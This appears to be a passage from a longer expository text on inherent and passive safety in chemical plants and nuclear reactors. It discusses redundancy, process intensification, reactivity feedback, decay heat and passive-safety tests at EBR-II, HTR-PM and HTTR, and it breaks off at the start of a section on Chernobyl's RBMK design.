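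Keeping systems separate reduces coupling but usually adds parts. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks when he accidentally set fire to the sealing foam around some cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables, including those for one reactor's emergency cooling systems and their backups, which ran close together. Operators used pumps meant for other jobs to keep the core covered with water. Separate routes would have required more cable and fire barriers to install and inspect, but one fire would have been much less likely to disable both the cooling systems and their backups.

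A buffer reduces coupling by keeping a reserve between two steps. If a tank between two units holds an hour's supply, the second unit can run for an hour after the first stops. The MIC tank at Bhopal was a buffer that let the plant make MIC and pesticide on separate schedules.

### Fermi 1

Fermi 1 was an experimental reactor near Detroit that used liquid sodium as its coolant. Its designers worried that if the fuel melted, it might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction, so they put a metal cone there to spread it out. Late in the project, they covered the cone with plates of zirconium, which melts at a higher temperature than steel.

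On October 5, 1966, operators raising the reactor's power noticed erratic readings and unusually high temperatures. Radiation alarms then went off, and the operators shut the reactor down. The flowing sodium had torn a zirconium plate loose and pushed it against the inlets at the bottom of the core, blocking the coolant. Fuel melted in two of the roughly 100 assemblies. Nobody was hurt. Finding the cause took many months, partly because, by most accounts, the plates were missing from the plant's drawings. The reactor did not restart until 1970, and it closed permanently two years later.

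A safety device is worth adding only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose an accident would otherwise begin *a* times a year, the device fails to stop a fraction *q* of these accidents, and it causes equally bad accidents *b* times a year. The total with the device is *aq* + *b* accidents a year, so it helps only if *b* is less than *a*(1 − *q*). If accidents would begin once in 100 years and the device stops nine in ten, it helps only if it causes accidents less often than about once in 111 years, a standard most devices meet easily. If accidents would begin only once in 100,000 years, the limit is about once in 111,000 years, and no test of a new part can demonstrate that. Devices that protect against very rare accidents therefore need the most scrutiny for accidents they might cause. Fermi 1 is a single case, so it does not show how often safety features cause accidents. The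 damage there was far smaller than in a full meltdown, so the plates could have caused some accidents like this one and still been worthwhile.

According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, automatic protection makes a plant less dependent on its operators but more dependent on the people who design, install, test and maintain the equipment.

### Does redundancy help?

Scott Sagan, whose work on nuclear weapons supported Perrow, extended this concern to redundancy in his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and in a 2004 article about guarding nuclear sites. He argued that backups can make a system less safe in several ways. One cause can disable both the main part and its backup. A failure in either part can go unnoticed while the other still works. People may also take more risks, or watch less carefully, because they trust the backup. Adding guards at a nuclear site also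 raises the chance that one of them is working with thieves.

The joint that failed on Challenger illustrates two of these problems. It had a second O-ring behind the first, but cold weather on the morning of the launch stiffened both. Managers had also known for years that hot gas was damaging the first ring, and having a second helped them justify further flights.

The downtime from hidden faults is easy to calculate. Suppose an idle backup pump breaks down once in ten years on average and nobody notices until the next test. With monthly tests, it is out of order about 0.4 percent of the time, and with yearly tests about 5 percent. If nobody tests it for ten years, it is out of order for about 37 percent of that time on average.

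A backup can also do harm directly. In a made-up example, an aircraft engine fails on one flight in a hundred, and one failure in fifty destroys the plane. Otherwise, the plane can fly as long as one engine works. The plane is lost on 100 flights in 10,000 with one engine, about 5 with two, 6 with three, and 8 with four. Each engine after the second adds more danger than it removes.

The same numbers also support redundancy, since the second engine cuts the risk by a factor of twenty. In 2010 an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart after takeoff from Singapore, and the fragments cut wires and fuel lines in the wing. The three other engines and the duplicate control systems let the crew bring all 469 people back safely. Sagan's critics can fairly point out that near misses, in which a backup worked, are evidence for redundancy as well as of danger.

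Redundancy works best against ordinary breakdowns that affect one part at a time, when people test the backup often and a failed backup does nothing worse than stop. Sagan's argument is strongest for backups that share a location, a design or a maintenance crew with the main part, or that can cause harm themselves, as guards and large jet engines can but a spare water pump seldom does. A different kind of backup helps against failures with a shared cause, as the improvised pumps did at Browns Ferry, but it also gives analysts more equipment to understand.

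### Ten minutes or thirty seconds

Process intensification means getting the same output from much smaller equipment. It is the main way to minimize a reactor's inventory, and it usually removes slack as well. If 1 cubic meter of liquid flows through a well-mixed vessel each minute, the average time the liquid stays inside, called the residence time, is 10 minutes when the vessel holds 10 cubic meters and 30 seconds when it holds 0.5 cubic meters.

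After *t* minutes, newly arrived liquid makes up a fraction 1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*) of the contents, where *τ* is the residence time. The table uses this formula to show the effect of one minute of bad feed and assumes free space above the liquid equal to a fifth of the liquid's volume.

| | 10 m³ of liquid | 0.5 m³ of liquid |
|---|---|---|
| Residence time | 10 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Time until it overflows, if the outlet shuts | 2 minutes | 6 seconds |
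| Share of the contents that is bad after one minute of bad feed | 10 percent | 86 percent |
| Spill from a broken vessel, if the feed stops at once | 10 m³ | 0.5 m³ |
| Spill from a broken vessel, if the feed stops after 10 minutes | 20 m³ | 10.5 m³ |

A disturbance affects the small vessel sooner and more strongly. Its twentyfold advantage in a spill shrinks to less than twofold if the feed runs for another ten minutes. Nobody can diagnose a fault in six seconds, so the small vessel needs fast automatic controls, whereas an operator might have managed the large one.

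In *A New Spin on Safety*, Hendershot describes one of several cases he and the chemical engineer William Luyben analyzed in 2004. A plant can carry out a nitration, a reaction with nitric acid that gives off a lot of heat, in either of two reactors. One is a 20-cubic-meter semi-batch reactor, in which operators load one ingredient first and add the other gradually. The other reactor holds 0.5 cubic meters, and both ingredients flow in continuously. The mixture can burn in either reactor, and it can detonate if it contains more than about 15 percent excess acid.

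The small reactor contains one-fortieth as much material as the large one. However, its mixture becomes unstable in about three minutes if the organic ingredient stops flowing while the acid continues, and both the controls that keep the two flows in proportion and the safety interlocks fail. The large reactor is less likely to reach an unstable mixture but has far more material that could explode. Hendershot does not choose between the designs, since both need added protection, but he thinks risk analysis can probably settle this case because the hazards of both are fires and explosions.

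Small reactors can be hard to run. *Troubleshooting Start-up of a Newly Built Intensified Heat Exchanger Reactor* (2016) describes a company that replaced a large batch process with a small loop reactor because of serious worries about safety and corrosion. Its engineers tried for seven months to start the new reactor, but the attempts kept ending in runaway temperatures and emergency shutdowns.

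Removing heat is one difficulty with small inventories. A reactor that makes the same output in a twentieth of the volume releases heat twenty times as fast per liter, but if it has the same shape, it has only 2.7 times as much surface per liter to lose heat through. Designers therefore use narrow tubes or channels, which have much more surface per liter. These reactors cool well while the coolant flows, but if it stops, the temperature climbs much faster than in a large tank.

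Running a reactor hotter is another way to shrink it. Chemical reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C, so a reactor that runs 50 °C hotter can be about 32 times smaller. AIChE's *Process Intensification* (2018) warns that unwanted side reactions also speed up, and may go unnoticed until an emergency unless engineers have tested the process at the real conditions.

Combining equipment leaves operators fewer ways to control a process. Tian and Pistikopoulos, in *Operability and Safety Considerations in Process Intensification*, compared a reactor followed by two distillation columns with a single column that does both jobs. Excluding feed properties, operators can adjust six settings on the separate units during operation but only two on the combined column. In the combined column, reaction and separation must also share one temperature and pressure, so the range of suitable conditions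 is narrower.

A small reactor can also shift the failure to other equipment. Etchells describes researchers whose small reactor converted only 20 percent of its reactants. Tens of liters of unreacted material flowed into a vessel not designed for the reaction, and the reaction ran away there.

Etchells also gives good reasons to intensify. Continuous reactors have fewer start-ups and shutdowns, when many accidents occur, and they rarely run away. In one British plant, six five-tonne batch reactors made a chemical from chlorine, and a leak of cooling water could have reacted violently with their contents. The company switched to a continuous loop that held less than a hundredth of the inventory, used a different reaction that needed no bulk chlorine, and was cooled by water sprayed on the outside of the pipes. The product diluted the ingredients in the loop, so the temperature rose by less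 than 20 °C.

Overall comparisons of intensified and conventional plants have had mixed results. According to *Safety Analysis for Process Intensification Involving Heat Integration*, some risk assessments found the intensified plants safer, while others found the two about equally safe.

### When a smaller plant is harder to analyze

For any proposed change, a designer can work out the worst outcome if every safeguard fails, and separately check whether the change adds or removes ways for the plant to malfunction.

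| Change | Worst outcome | Behaviors to analyze |
|---|---|---|
| Condensing vapor at the top of the column | Smaller | Fewer |
| Hose connectors that fit only one way | Same | Fewer |
| A second backup pump | Same | More |
| Nitration in 0.5 m³ instead of 20 m³ | Smaller | More, and they develop faster |

Changes that improve one column and leave the other alone are easy to accept on safety grounds. A backup pump is justified only if it makes accidents less likely. The nitration reactor is the hard case, and the answer depends on how much harm its smaller worst outcome could still do. If a wall or some distance can protect everyone from the loss of the whole contents, the designer should choose the small reactor, because its extra failure modes then threaten production more than lives. The nitroglycerine engineers were in this position once they had only a kilogram to contain.

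Half a cubic meter of explosive liquid weighs around half a tonne, which is too much to ignore. The distance a blast reaches grows with the cube root of the mass, so an explosion in the 20-cubic-meter reactor would damage an area about twelve times as large. If people are spread evenly around the plant, the small reactor is the better choice unless it is more than twelve times as likely to explode. If the ratio of the two likelihoods is close to twelve or very uncertain, the designer should check whether the automatic protection can act within the three minutes available, and should not count on an operator to do so.

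It is often better to keep the slack but store it in something less dangerous. A pesticide plant can keep a stock of finished carbaryl instead of MIC. Designers can also use physical laws to make a fast process correct itself. In the small nitroglycerine reactor, the flow of acid creates a partial vacuum that sucks in the glycerine, so if the acid stops, the glycerine stops too, without a controller. If the chemistry allowed the organic ingredient to draw in the acid in the same way, the nitration reactor could be small without the failure that makes it dangerous in three minutes.

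## Reactors that limit their own power and cool themselves

Nuclear engineers also look for physical effects that can replace a controller, as the flow of acid does in the small nitroglycerine reactor. In an emergency, they need these effects to stop the chain reaction and then to remove the heat that the fuel keeps producing for weeks. At Three Mile Island, the chain reaction stopped but the heat removal failed.

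### Reactivity and feedback

Each fission, or splitting of an atom, releases neutrons that can split more atoms. Engineers write *k* for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Power holds steady when *k* is 1, grows when it is higher and falls when it is lower. Reactivity, (*k* − 1)/*k*, measures how far *k* is from 1. Control rods lower reactivity by absorbing neutrons.

A reactor would be nearly impossible to control if fission released all its neutrons immediately. The European Nuclear Society's *Neutron Kinetics of the Chernobyl Accident* uses a model in which a neutron lives for a thousandth of a second, so a reactivity of 0.001 would multiply the power by 2.7 every second. But about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 come from fission products, on average 13 seconds after the fission. With these delayed neutrons included, the power takes nearly a minute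 to grow by the same factor.

This share is called the delayed neutron fraction. If reactivity reaches it, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction on their own and the minute shrinks to a second or less. Engineers call that amount of reactivity one dollar, and a hundredth of it one cent. Fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons and mostly run on heavier elements such as plutonium, have a smaller dollar. *Reactor Physics*, a set of lecture slides, gives a value of 0.0035 for them.

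Reactivity also changes with temperature. Uranium-238, which makes up most of the fuel in ordinary reactors, captures neutrons of certain energies without splitting. When the fuel heats up, its atoms vibrate faster and capture neutrons over a wider range of energies, which leaves fewer for fission. The fuel-temperature coefficient measures this effect, known as Doppler feedback, and is negative in almost every power reactor. In the formula given in Argonne National Laboratory's *Net Reactivity*, the feedback depends on the ratio of the absolute temperatures before and after heating. Heating the fuel from 600 to 1,200 kelvin therefore lowers reactivity by as much as heating it from 1,200 to 2,400, so the effect weakens as the fuel gets hotter.

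The void coefficient measures how reactivity changes as steam replaces liquid coolant. In most power reactors the cooling water also slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more easily, so boiling weakens the reaction. If another material slows the neutrons, boiling mainly removes coolant that absorbs them, so it can strengthen the reaction, as it did at Chernobyl.

Suppose that all these effects together lower reactivity by 0.00005 for every degree, and that a fault adds 0.002. Power rises and the core heats up. Once it is 40 °C hotter, the feedback has cancelled the addition and power stops rising. In general,

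Δ*T* = added reactivity / strength of the feedback per degree

This formula does not depend on the cause of the fault, so a worn relay, a careless operator and an unforeseen fault all lead to the same 40 °C if they add the same reactivity. An analyst therefore needs to find the most reactivity that anything could add, which is much easier than listing every possible cause. With a positive coefficient, no temperature rise can cancel the added reactivity, because heating adds more. Power climbs until a shutdown system stops it or the core breaks apart, so the analyst has to show that the shutdown system is fast enough for every event that could start the climb.

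Operators of Japan's HTTR, a 30-megawatt research reactor cooled by helium, tested whether it would limit its own power between 2002 and 2006 by deliberately pulling out control rods. *Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR* (Nagasumi, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes the runs that started at 80 percent power. The operators withdrew the central pair of rods by 20, 30 or 40 millimeters, at 1 or 5 millimeters a second, and cut the power to all the other rod drives. Each time, the reactor's power rose, peaked and settled at a new level. Pulling the rods faster gave a higher peak, but the final level depended only on how far they were pulled.

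Power in a reactor with negative feedback can still reach a dangerous peak if the disturbance is large enough. *Analysis of Reactivity Induced Accident for Control Rods Ejection* (2013) models the sudden loss of control rods from a 200-megawatt gas-cooled reactor with negative feedback. Adding half a dollar of reactivity raised power to 4.5 times its starting value, and adding a full dollar raised it to 53.5 times.

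A feedback that raises power can also act before the ones that lower it. Hummel (2015) modeled a proposed Canadian reactor that has a negative void coefficient overall but gains reactivity when it loses the water right around the fuel. Power surged briefly in some simulated accidents, and Hummel concluded that the design might need a fast shutdown system to limit damage to the fuel.

### A reactivity balance for sodium-cooled reactors

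Most sodium-cooled reactors are fast reactors. Liquid sodium conducts heat more than a hundred times as well as water, and at ordinary pressure it does not boil until about 880 °C, so the reactor does not have to run at high pressure. Wade and Fujita (1989), in *Trends Versus Reactor Size of Passive Reactivity Shutdown and Control Performance*, showed that whether such a reactor can shut itself down depends on ratios between a few coefficients that operators can measure. Their balance is

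(*P* − 1)*A* + (*P*/*F* − 1)*B* + δ*T*<sub>in</sub>*C* + Δρ<sub>ext</sub> = 0

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *P*, *F* | Power and coolant flow, as fractions of their normal values |
| *A* | Reactivity that depends on power, mainly because the fuel is hotter than the coolant around it |
| *B* | Reactivity that depends on *P*/*F*, which determines how much the sodium heats up in the core |
| *C* | Reactivity for each degree of change in the temperature of the incoming sodium |
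| δ*T*<sub>in</sub> | Change in that incoming temperature |
| Δρ<sub>ext</sub> | Reactivity from outside, such as a moving control rod |

*A*, *B* and *C* are all negative in a well-behaved design. At normal full power, every term is zero. After a disturbance, the reactor settles into a state where the terms again add up to zero. The balance is called "quasi-static" because it describes slow changes and steady states, not fast surges.

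A fault outside the core can affect it only by changing the coolant flow, the coolant's inlet temperature or the external reactivity. As long as the core keeps its shape and stays filled with sodium, an analyst who bounds these three quantities has covered many faults that nobody listed.

Suppose the pumps stop and the control rods do not move. Then Δρ<sub>ext</sub> is zero. A large pool of sodium keeps the incoming temperature almost constant for a while, so δ*T*<sub>in</sub> is close to zero too. Power drops to a few percent of normal, so *P* − 1 is nearly −1. This leaves

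−*A* + (*P*/*F* − 1)*B* = 0, so *P*/*F* = 1 + *A*/*B*

The sodium's temperature gain in the core is proportional to *P*/*F*, so *A*/*B* determines how much hotter than normal the sodium ends up. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) gives the figures for Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a small reactor in Idaho. *A* and *B* totaled −30 cents, and *B* made up at least 85 percent of that, so *A*/*B* was at most 4.5/25.5, or 0.18. The sodium normally gained about 100 °C in the core, so after a loss of flow its gain should settle at no more than about 118 °C.

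EBR-II performed this well because it used metal fuel, which conducts heat well and so was only a little hotter than the sodium. Oxide fuel conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter, so it cools much more when power falls. The Doppler effect, which reduces reactivity as fuel heats up, adds it back as the fuel cools, and the sodium has to get hotter to compensate. If *A*/*B* were 1.5 in a reactor whose sodium normally gains 150 °C and leaves at 500 °C, the outlet would settle at 725 °C. A strong Doppler effect helps when a control rod slips out, but it makes a loss of flow worse.

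Sakaba (2016), in *Passive Safety Features and Severe Accident Scenarios*, applied the balance to a small metal-fueled reactor for Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, with a provisional outlet temperature limit of 650 °C. The results include two devices, a gas expansion module and a rod stop. The module is a tube at the edge of the core with gas trapped at the top. While the pumps run, their pressure keeps the tube full of sodium, which reflects neutrons back into the core. When the pumps stop, the gas pushes the sodium out and more neutrons escape. The rod stop limits how far a control rod can be withdrawn.

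| Event, with no shutdown | Added device | Final outlet temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps stop | None | 670 °C |
| Pumps stop | One gas expansion module | 500 °C |
| One control rod comes out fully (+250 cents) | None | 990 °C |
| Control rod comes out as far as it can (+25 cents) | Rod stop | 560 °C |
| Control rod comes out, then pumps stop | Rod stop | 820 °C |
| Control rod comes out, then pumps stop | Rod stop and two gas expansion modules | 490 °C |
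| Plant stops removing heat from the sodium | None | 430 °C |

Because 990 °C is above sodium's boiling point, the core would not survive. Between the two rod-withdrawal results, each additional cent of reactivity adds about 2 °C. Limiting the reactivity a rod can add therefore applies Kletz's principle of minimization. But the operators would have to reset the stop while the reactor runs, and Sakaba asks whether that can be made reliable enough given human error.

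Sakaba also left out a feedback that helps limit power. As the core heats up, it spreads outward and more neutrons escape. The size of the effect depends on how the long steel fuel assemblies bend against each other, which is hard to predict, especially in Japan, where designers clamp the core tightly against earthquakes. In *Fast Flux Test Facility (FFTF) Feedback Reactivity Components*, Nguyen used 1986 tests at the facility, in Washington State, to separate the effect of this spreading from those of the bending, the lengthening of the fuel and the movement of the control rods. Such measurements make a running reactor easier to analyze, but designers need the numbers before construction.

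### EBR-II in April 1986

EBR-II produced up to 62.5 megawatts of heat, and its core, pumps and heat exchanger sat in one large tank of sodium. Its staff prepared for the final tests by running eighteen milder loss-of-flow tests, beginning in May 1985 at 16.7 percent power. After each test they compared the measured temperatures with the predictions and explained any difference before continuing.

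Delayed neutrons keep a reactor's power up for a while, so if the flow drops too fast, the sodium overheats before the reactor settles at its resting point. The predicted peak temperature of the hottest fuel cladding (the steel tube around the fuel), with an allowance for uncertainty, was 604 °C when the pumps took 600 seconds to stop from full power. It was 672 °C for 300 seconds and 802 °C for 95 seconds, even with a small auxiliary pump running on batteries in the 95-second case.

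The usual limit for events of this kind was 715 °C, so the staff first had to show that the fuel could withstand higher temperatures. They heated fuel in a furnace, then ran a special assembly at high temperature inside the reactor until its cladding broke. The fuel lasted longer than their formula predicted, and the break released fission gas harmlessly.

On the morning of April 3, 1986, with the reactor at full power, the staff bypassed the signals that would normally have shut it down and cut the power to the main pumps, as a blackout would. The pumps coasted to a stop in about 95 seconds. As the core heated, it expanded and power fell. Core temperatures peaked after about a minute and a half, closely following the predictions, and the sodium stayed well below boiling. The core exit temperature then fell back toward its normal value, as the balance predicts when *A*/*B* is small.

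That afternoon they brought the reactor back to full power and stopped the flow in the second sodium loop, so that almost no heat could leave the tank. By the time the incoming sodium was 42 °C warmer, the chain reaction had stopped. The balance gives the same rise. With the pumps still running and *P* near zero, δ*T*<sub>in</sub> is (*A* + *B*)/*C*, or 30 cents divided by 0.4 cents per degree Fahrenheit, which is 75 °F (42 °C). (Planchon and colleagues also print *C* as 0.22 cents per degree Celsius, but this is a conversion error for 0.72.) The temperature at the top of the core only fell. The staff did not have to bypass any of the normal shutdown signals, because nothing came close to triggering them.

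Planchon and colleagues chose to stop the second loop completely because this is at least as bad as any failure of a feedwater pump, valve or controller farther along, so one test covered all of those failures. Neither test damaged the reactor.

The tests still relied on active protection. A special temperature sensor would have dropped the control rods if the loss-of-flow test had gone wrong. The staff also cut power to the motors that move the rods, because their analysis showed that a rod coming out during the test could easily overpower the feedbacks. The pumps took 95 seconds to stop only because engineers had rebuilt their controls to keep the spinning motor-generators connected. If the pumps had stopped much faster at high power, the reactor would have needed the sensor to drop the rods.

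EBR-II was also small. The Fast Flux Test Facility (FFTF) was about six times as powerful and used oxide fuel. *SAS4A/SASSYS-1 Validation with FFTF Tests* (Thomas, Sumner and Moisseytsev, 2025) still uses the reactor's thirteen loss-of-flow tests without shutdown to check an Argonne computer code. None of the tests started above half power, and the reactor had gas expansion modules to help reduce power.

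### Heat after shutdown

In the 1940s the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner found a simple approximation for decay heat, which the fission products in the fuel give off after the chain reaction stops:

*P*/*P*₀ = 0.0622 [*t*<sup>−0.2</sup> − (*t* + *T*)<sup>−0.2</sup>]

Here *P*₀ is the power before shutdown, *t* is the time since shutdown and *T* is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. One hour after shutdown, *t*<sup>−0.2</sup> is 0.194. If the reactor had run for a year, the second term is 0.032, and the result is 0.0622 × 0.163, or about 1 percent of *P*₀.

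| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Large reactor (3,000 MW of heat) | Small module (200 MW of heat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 181 MW | 12 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW | 2.0 MW |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW | 0.9 MW |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 3.9 MW | 0.26 MW |

Thirty megawatts can boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. No design can eliminate this heat, so engineers have to provide a way to remove it.

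Natural circulation is one way to cool a reactor without a pump. Hot liquid is lighter than cold liquid, so if heat is removed above the core, the liquid rises from the core, cools and sinks back. Some sodium reactors pass the heat to air rising past the outside of the vessel. Natural circulation works well at low power. At 1 percent of full power and 5 percent of normal flow, the sodium heats up only a fifth as much as usual in the core.

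The second way is conduction through a core that is small and produces little heat per liter. In China's HTR-PM, a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, about 3.2 megawatts come from each cubic meter of core, roughly a thirtieth of the figure for an ordinary pressurized water reactor. In a long cylinder that generates heat evenly, the center is hotter than the edge by

Δ*T* = *qR*²/4*κ*

where *q* is the heat per cubic meter, *R* the radius and *κ* the conductivity. A day after shutdown, *q* is about 14,000 watts in HTR-PM's core. With a radius of 1.5 meters and an assumed conductivity of 15 watts per meter per degree, the center is about 525 °C hotter than the edge. This is a crude estimate, because it treats the heat flow as steady. But with thirty times the power density the formula gives nearly 16,000 °C, so an ordinary core would melt long before conduction could cool it. Doubling the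 radius would quadruple the difference. A plant that relies on conduction therefore needs several small cores where another plant has one large one. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* reports that electricity from HTR-PM costs about 20 percent more than from commercial pressurized water reactors, though its designers expect mass production to close the gap.

The third part of the design is fuel that tolerates the heat. Each grain of uranium oxide is coated with porous carbon, dense carbon, silicon carbide and more dense carbon, making a particle about a millimeter across. A graphite ball six centimeters wide contains about 12,000 of these particles. The layers hold in fission products up to at least 1,620 °C.

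### Tests of two gas-cooled reactors

HTR-PM, at Shidao Bay in Shandong, has two reactor modules that drive one turbine. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, from the German nuclear safety organization GRS, gives each module's capacity as 250 megawatts of heat. In August 2023 engineers from Tsinghua University cut the power to the helium blower and feedwater pumps of one module while it was producing 200 megawatts. They repeated the test on the other module in September.

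The reactors were monitored for 50 hours without any emergency cooling. Duckett reports in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* that the temperature initially spiked to around 900 °C, more than 700 degrees below the fuel's limit, then fell and levelled off. According to Nuclear Engineering International, conditions settled after about 35 hours and the fuel did not deteriorate.

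These tests are strong evidence that a commercial-sized module can shed its decay heat. They are weaker evidence that the chain reaction limits itself, because cutting the power also triggered the automatic shutdown, which inserted the control rods. The modules were running at 80 percent of capacity, so they had about a fifth less decay heat to shed than at full power.

A test at Japan's HTTR in 2024 filled part of that gap. Operators stopped all the helium circulators at the full 30 megawatts and kept the control rods from going in. JAEA's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) reports that the rising temperature brought power close to zero within fifteen minutes. Reactivity then increased as the core cooled and xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, decayed. After about 14 hours the chain reaction restarted without anyone touching the controls.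 Power rose for a while and then settled at 1.2 percent, or 0.36 megawatts, which matched the heat escaping through the vessel wall. Calculations put the fuel at about 800 °C.

The reactor had therefore reached a safe state on its own without shutting down, and someone would still have had to insert the control rods eventually. Pumps also kept water circulating through cooling panels around the vessel. A separate test without this cooling started from only 9 megawatts. The NEA's *Loss of Forced Coolant (LOFC) joint project extended to 2027* lists that test among three completed scenarios.

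HTTR has about an eighth of the capacity of one HTR-PM module. Between them, the two reactors have shown that this type of reactor can limit its own power and cool itself, but no commercial-sized one has yet done both at once from full power.

### Degrees of passivity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sorts passive safety features into four categories. None of these features may depend on outside power or on a person to start them.

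| Category | What the feature may use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | No signal, moving parts or moving fluid | Heat conducted through graphite and the vessel wall |
| B | A moving fluid | Natural circulation of sodium |
| C | Moving mechanical parts | A magnet that weakens when hot and drops a control rod |
| D | A signal to start, and stored energy such as gravity or a battery | Control rods that fall when a signal releases a clutch |

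HTR-PM's tests relied on category D to stop the chain reaction and mostly on A and B to remove the heat. Under a stricter definition, such as one that rules out any signal, category D is not passive. The negative feedback in the core is in none of the categories, because it is a property of the fuel and coolant, not an added device. Kletz would have called this feedback inherent, at least with respect to a runaway of power, though the main hazard, the radioactive material, remains.

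A feature in category A is not always more dependable than one in category D. Wikipedia's *Passive nuclear safety* quotes the IAEA's warning that "passivity is not synonymous with reliability or availability". The agency adds that active systems allow much more precise control, which operators may want during an accident.

The natural forces that drive cooling are weak, so small deviations matter. Suppose the cooler in a sodium loop is 5 meters above the core and the hot side is 100 °C hotter than the cold side. The hot sodium is lighter by about 23 kilograms per cubic meter, so the driving pressure is 23 × 9.8 × 5, or about 1,100 pascals, roughly a hundredth of an atmosphere. A gas pocket that fills 10 centimeters of the downward pipe reduces that pressure by about 830 pascals, or three-quarters. The same pocket would offset only about 0.2 percent of the pressure from a pump that delivers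 4 atmospheres.

A passive system can fail without anything breaking, because its coolant flow is weaker than expected. Functional-failure analysis estimates how often this would happen. Analysts choose the uncertain inputs, such as friction, conductivity and starting power, and assign a range of likely values to each. They then draw sets of values at random, run a computer model for each set, and count how many runs exceed a limit such as the fuel's maximum temperature.

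*An Integrated Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactors* (2024) describes 200 such runs of a gas-cooled reactor that loses its forced flow while the helium stays under pressure. The fuel never got hotter than 1,105 °C, partly because currents in the helium carried heat away from the hottest parts. If no run in 200 fails, the failure probability is below about 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 this way would take about 30,000 runs, though more efficient sampling methods exist.

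Repeating a simulation does not correct an error that every run shares. Neutron damage can cut graphite's thermal conductivity by more than 90%, so a model that uses values for fresh graphite can underestimate the peak fuel temperature by more than 100 °C. If a pipe breaks and the helium escapes, most of the helpful convection currents disappear too. Completeness uncertainty therefore also arises within the model of a single system. Engineers can estimate a pump's reliability from thousands of pumps that have run for years, but they have no such record for natural circulation in a new reactor. Direct tests like those at HTR-PM are the best remedy, though each covers only one set of conditions.

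### Sodium, graphite and the size of the core

Coolants that remove heat well can create other hazards. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and the Generation IV International Forum (2020) lists sodium fires among the issues its design guidelines must address. In December 1995, sodium leaked from a pipe at Monju, a Japanese prototype reactor, and caught fire. Nobody was hurt, but the reactor did not run again until 2010.

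Graphite does not melt, but hot graphite oxidizes if air or steam gets in. GRS considers a serious entry of air unlikely because it would take two simultaneous leaks to create a chimney-like draft. Water is harder to keep out, since the steam side of HTR-PM is at a higher pressure than the helium. Water in the core would raise reactivity, corrode the graphite and open the safety valves, so the designers placed the steam generator lower than the core and provided a way to isolate it. HTR-PM also has no pressure-tight containment building and relies on the coated particles to hold in most of the radioactive material. For these reasons, GRS describes it as having inherently safe characteristics rather than as an inherently safe reactor, in line with IAEA advice from the early 1990s. Hendershot made much the same point about chemical plants.

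In a sodium-cooled fast reactor, losing sodium near the middle of a large core adds reactivity, because the neutrons stay faster and each fission they cause releases more of them. Near the edge, more neutrons escape and reactivity falls. In a small core, the escape effect is the larger one. The American Nuclear Society's *Achieving passive safety in even large SFR cores* says that, because of this, designers have struggled for decades to keep the passive safety of small cores at larger sizes. It proposes Autonomous Reactivity Control, in which a heated liquid expands and pushes a neutron absorber into the core. This should work without signals or power, but it adds a device that a small core doesn't need.

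Melting fuel is a second source of positive reactivity. According to *Inherent Prevention and Mitigation of Severe Accident Consequences in Sodium-Cooled Fast Reactors*, the fuel in a fast reactor is not normally in its most reactive arrangement, so fuel that melts and moves can strengthen the chain reaction. In an ordinary water-cooled reactor, fuel that slumps together usually has too little water around it to do this. Once fuel melts and moves, the quasi-static balance no longer applies, because it assumes the core keeps its shape.

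Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has argued for years that sodium-cooled fast reactors are likely to be less safe than ordinary water-cooled ones, mainly because sodium can burn and because power can rise quickly if the sodium boils. Designers reply that sodium normally leaves the core more than 300 °C below its boiling point, that the reactor is not under pressure that could force the sodium out through a break, and that metal fuel reduces power long before boiling starts. Planchon and colleagues calculated that the favorable feedbacks of EBR-II are typical of metal-fueled reactors of all sizes.

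The designers have good evidence about slow losses of cooling because they have tested them. Lyman's concern is strongest for faster events and combined failures, such as a rod withdrawal followed by a loss of flow, where the evidence is mostly calculations. *How do metal alloy fuel fast reactors respond to rapid reactivity insertion*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes a reader, Bill Hannahan, who complained that advocates had never published a model of a rapid rise in reactivity in a full-sized core.

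That goes too far, because *Severe Accident Approach* (Tentner, Parma and colleagues, 2010) reviews calculations of core-destroying accidents from Japan, France and the United States. But some of the gaps are real. Sakaba described the analysis as very uncertain once the cladding fails, and asked Argonne for data on where molten metal fuel goes and whether it can still be cooled. Sakaba thought a large release of mechanical energy was unlikely, because the fuel would move slowly and under little pressure.

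Designers disagree about how much to rely on feedback. The American approach that Tentner and colleagues review aims to keep the core undamaged even when the safety systems fail. In case the core melts anyway, the Japanese design they review also has channels inside the fuel assemblies that let molten fuel escape before it can collect, and trays at the bottom of the vessel that catch and cool it. The trays do not depend on the feedback coefficients, so they could still help if the calculations behind those coefficients were wrong.

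## The RBMK reactor and the positive void coefficient

In April 1986, engineers at EBR-II in the United States and at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine tested how a reactor behaves as its pumps slow down. The EBR-II staff had explained every difference between prediction and measurement before their test. At Chernobyl and a sister plant, measurements had contradicted the designers' calculations for years, and nobody had resolved the difference when the Chernobyl reactor exploded during its test on April 26.

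Chernobyl Unit 4 was an RBMK, a type that only the Soviet Union built. INSAG, the IAEA's safety advisory group, gives the fullest account of its design in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The annexes contain the reports of two Soviet investigations, one led by N. A. Shteynberg and the other by A. A. Abagyan.

### Graphite, water and steam

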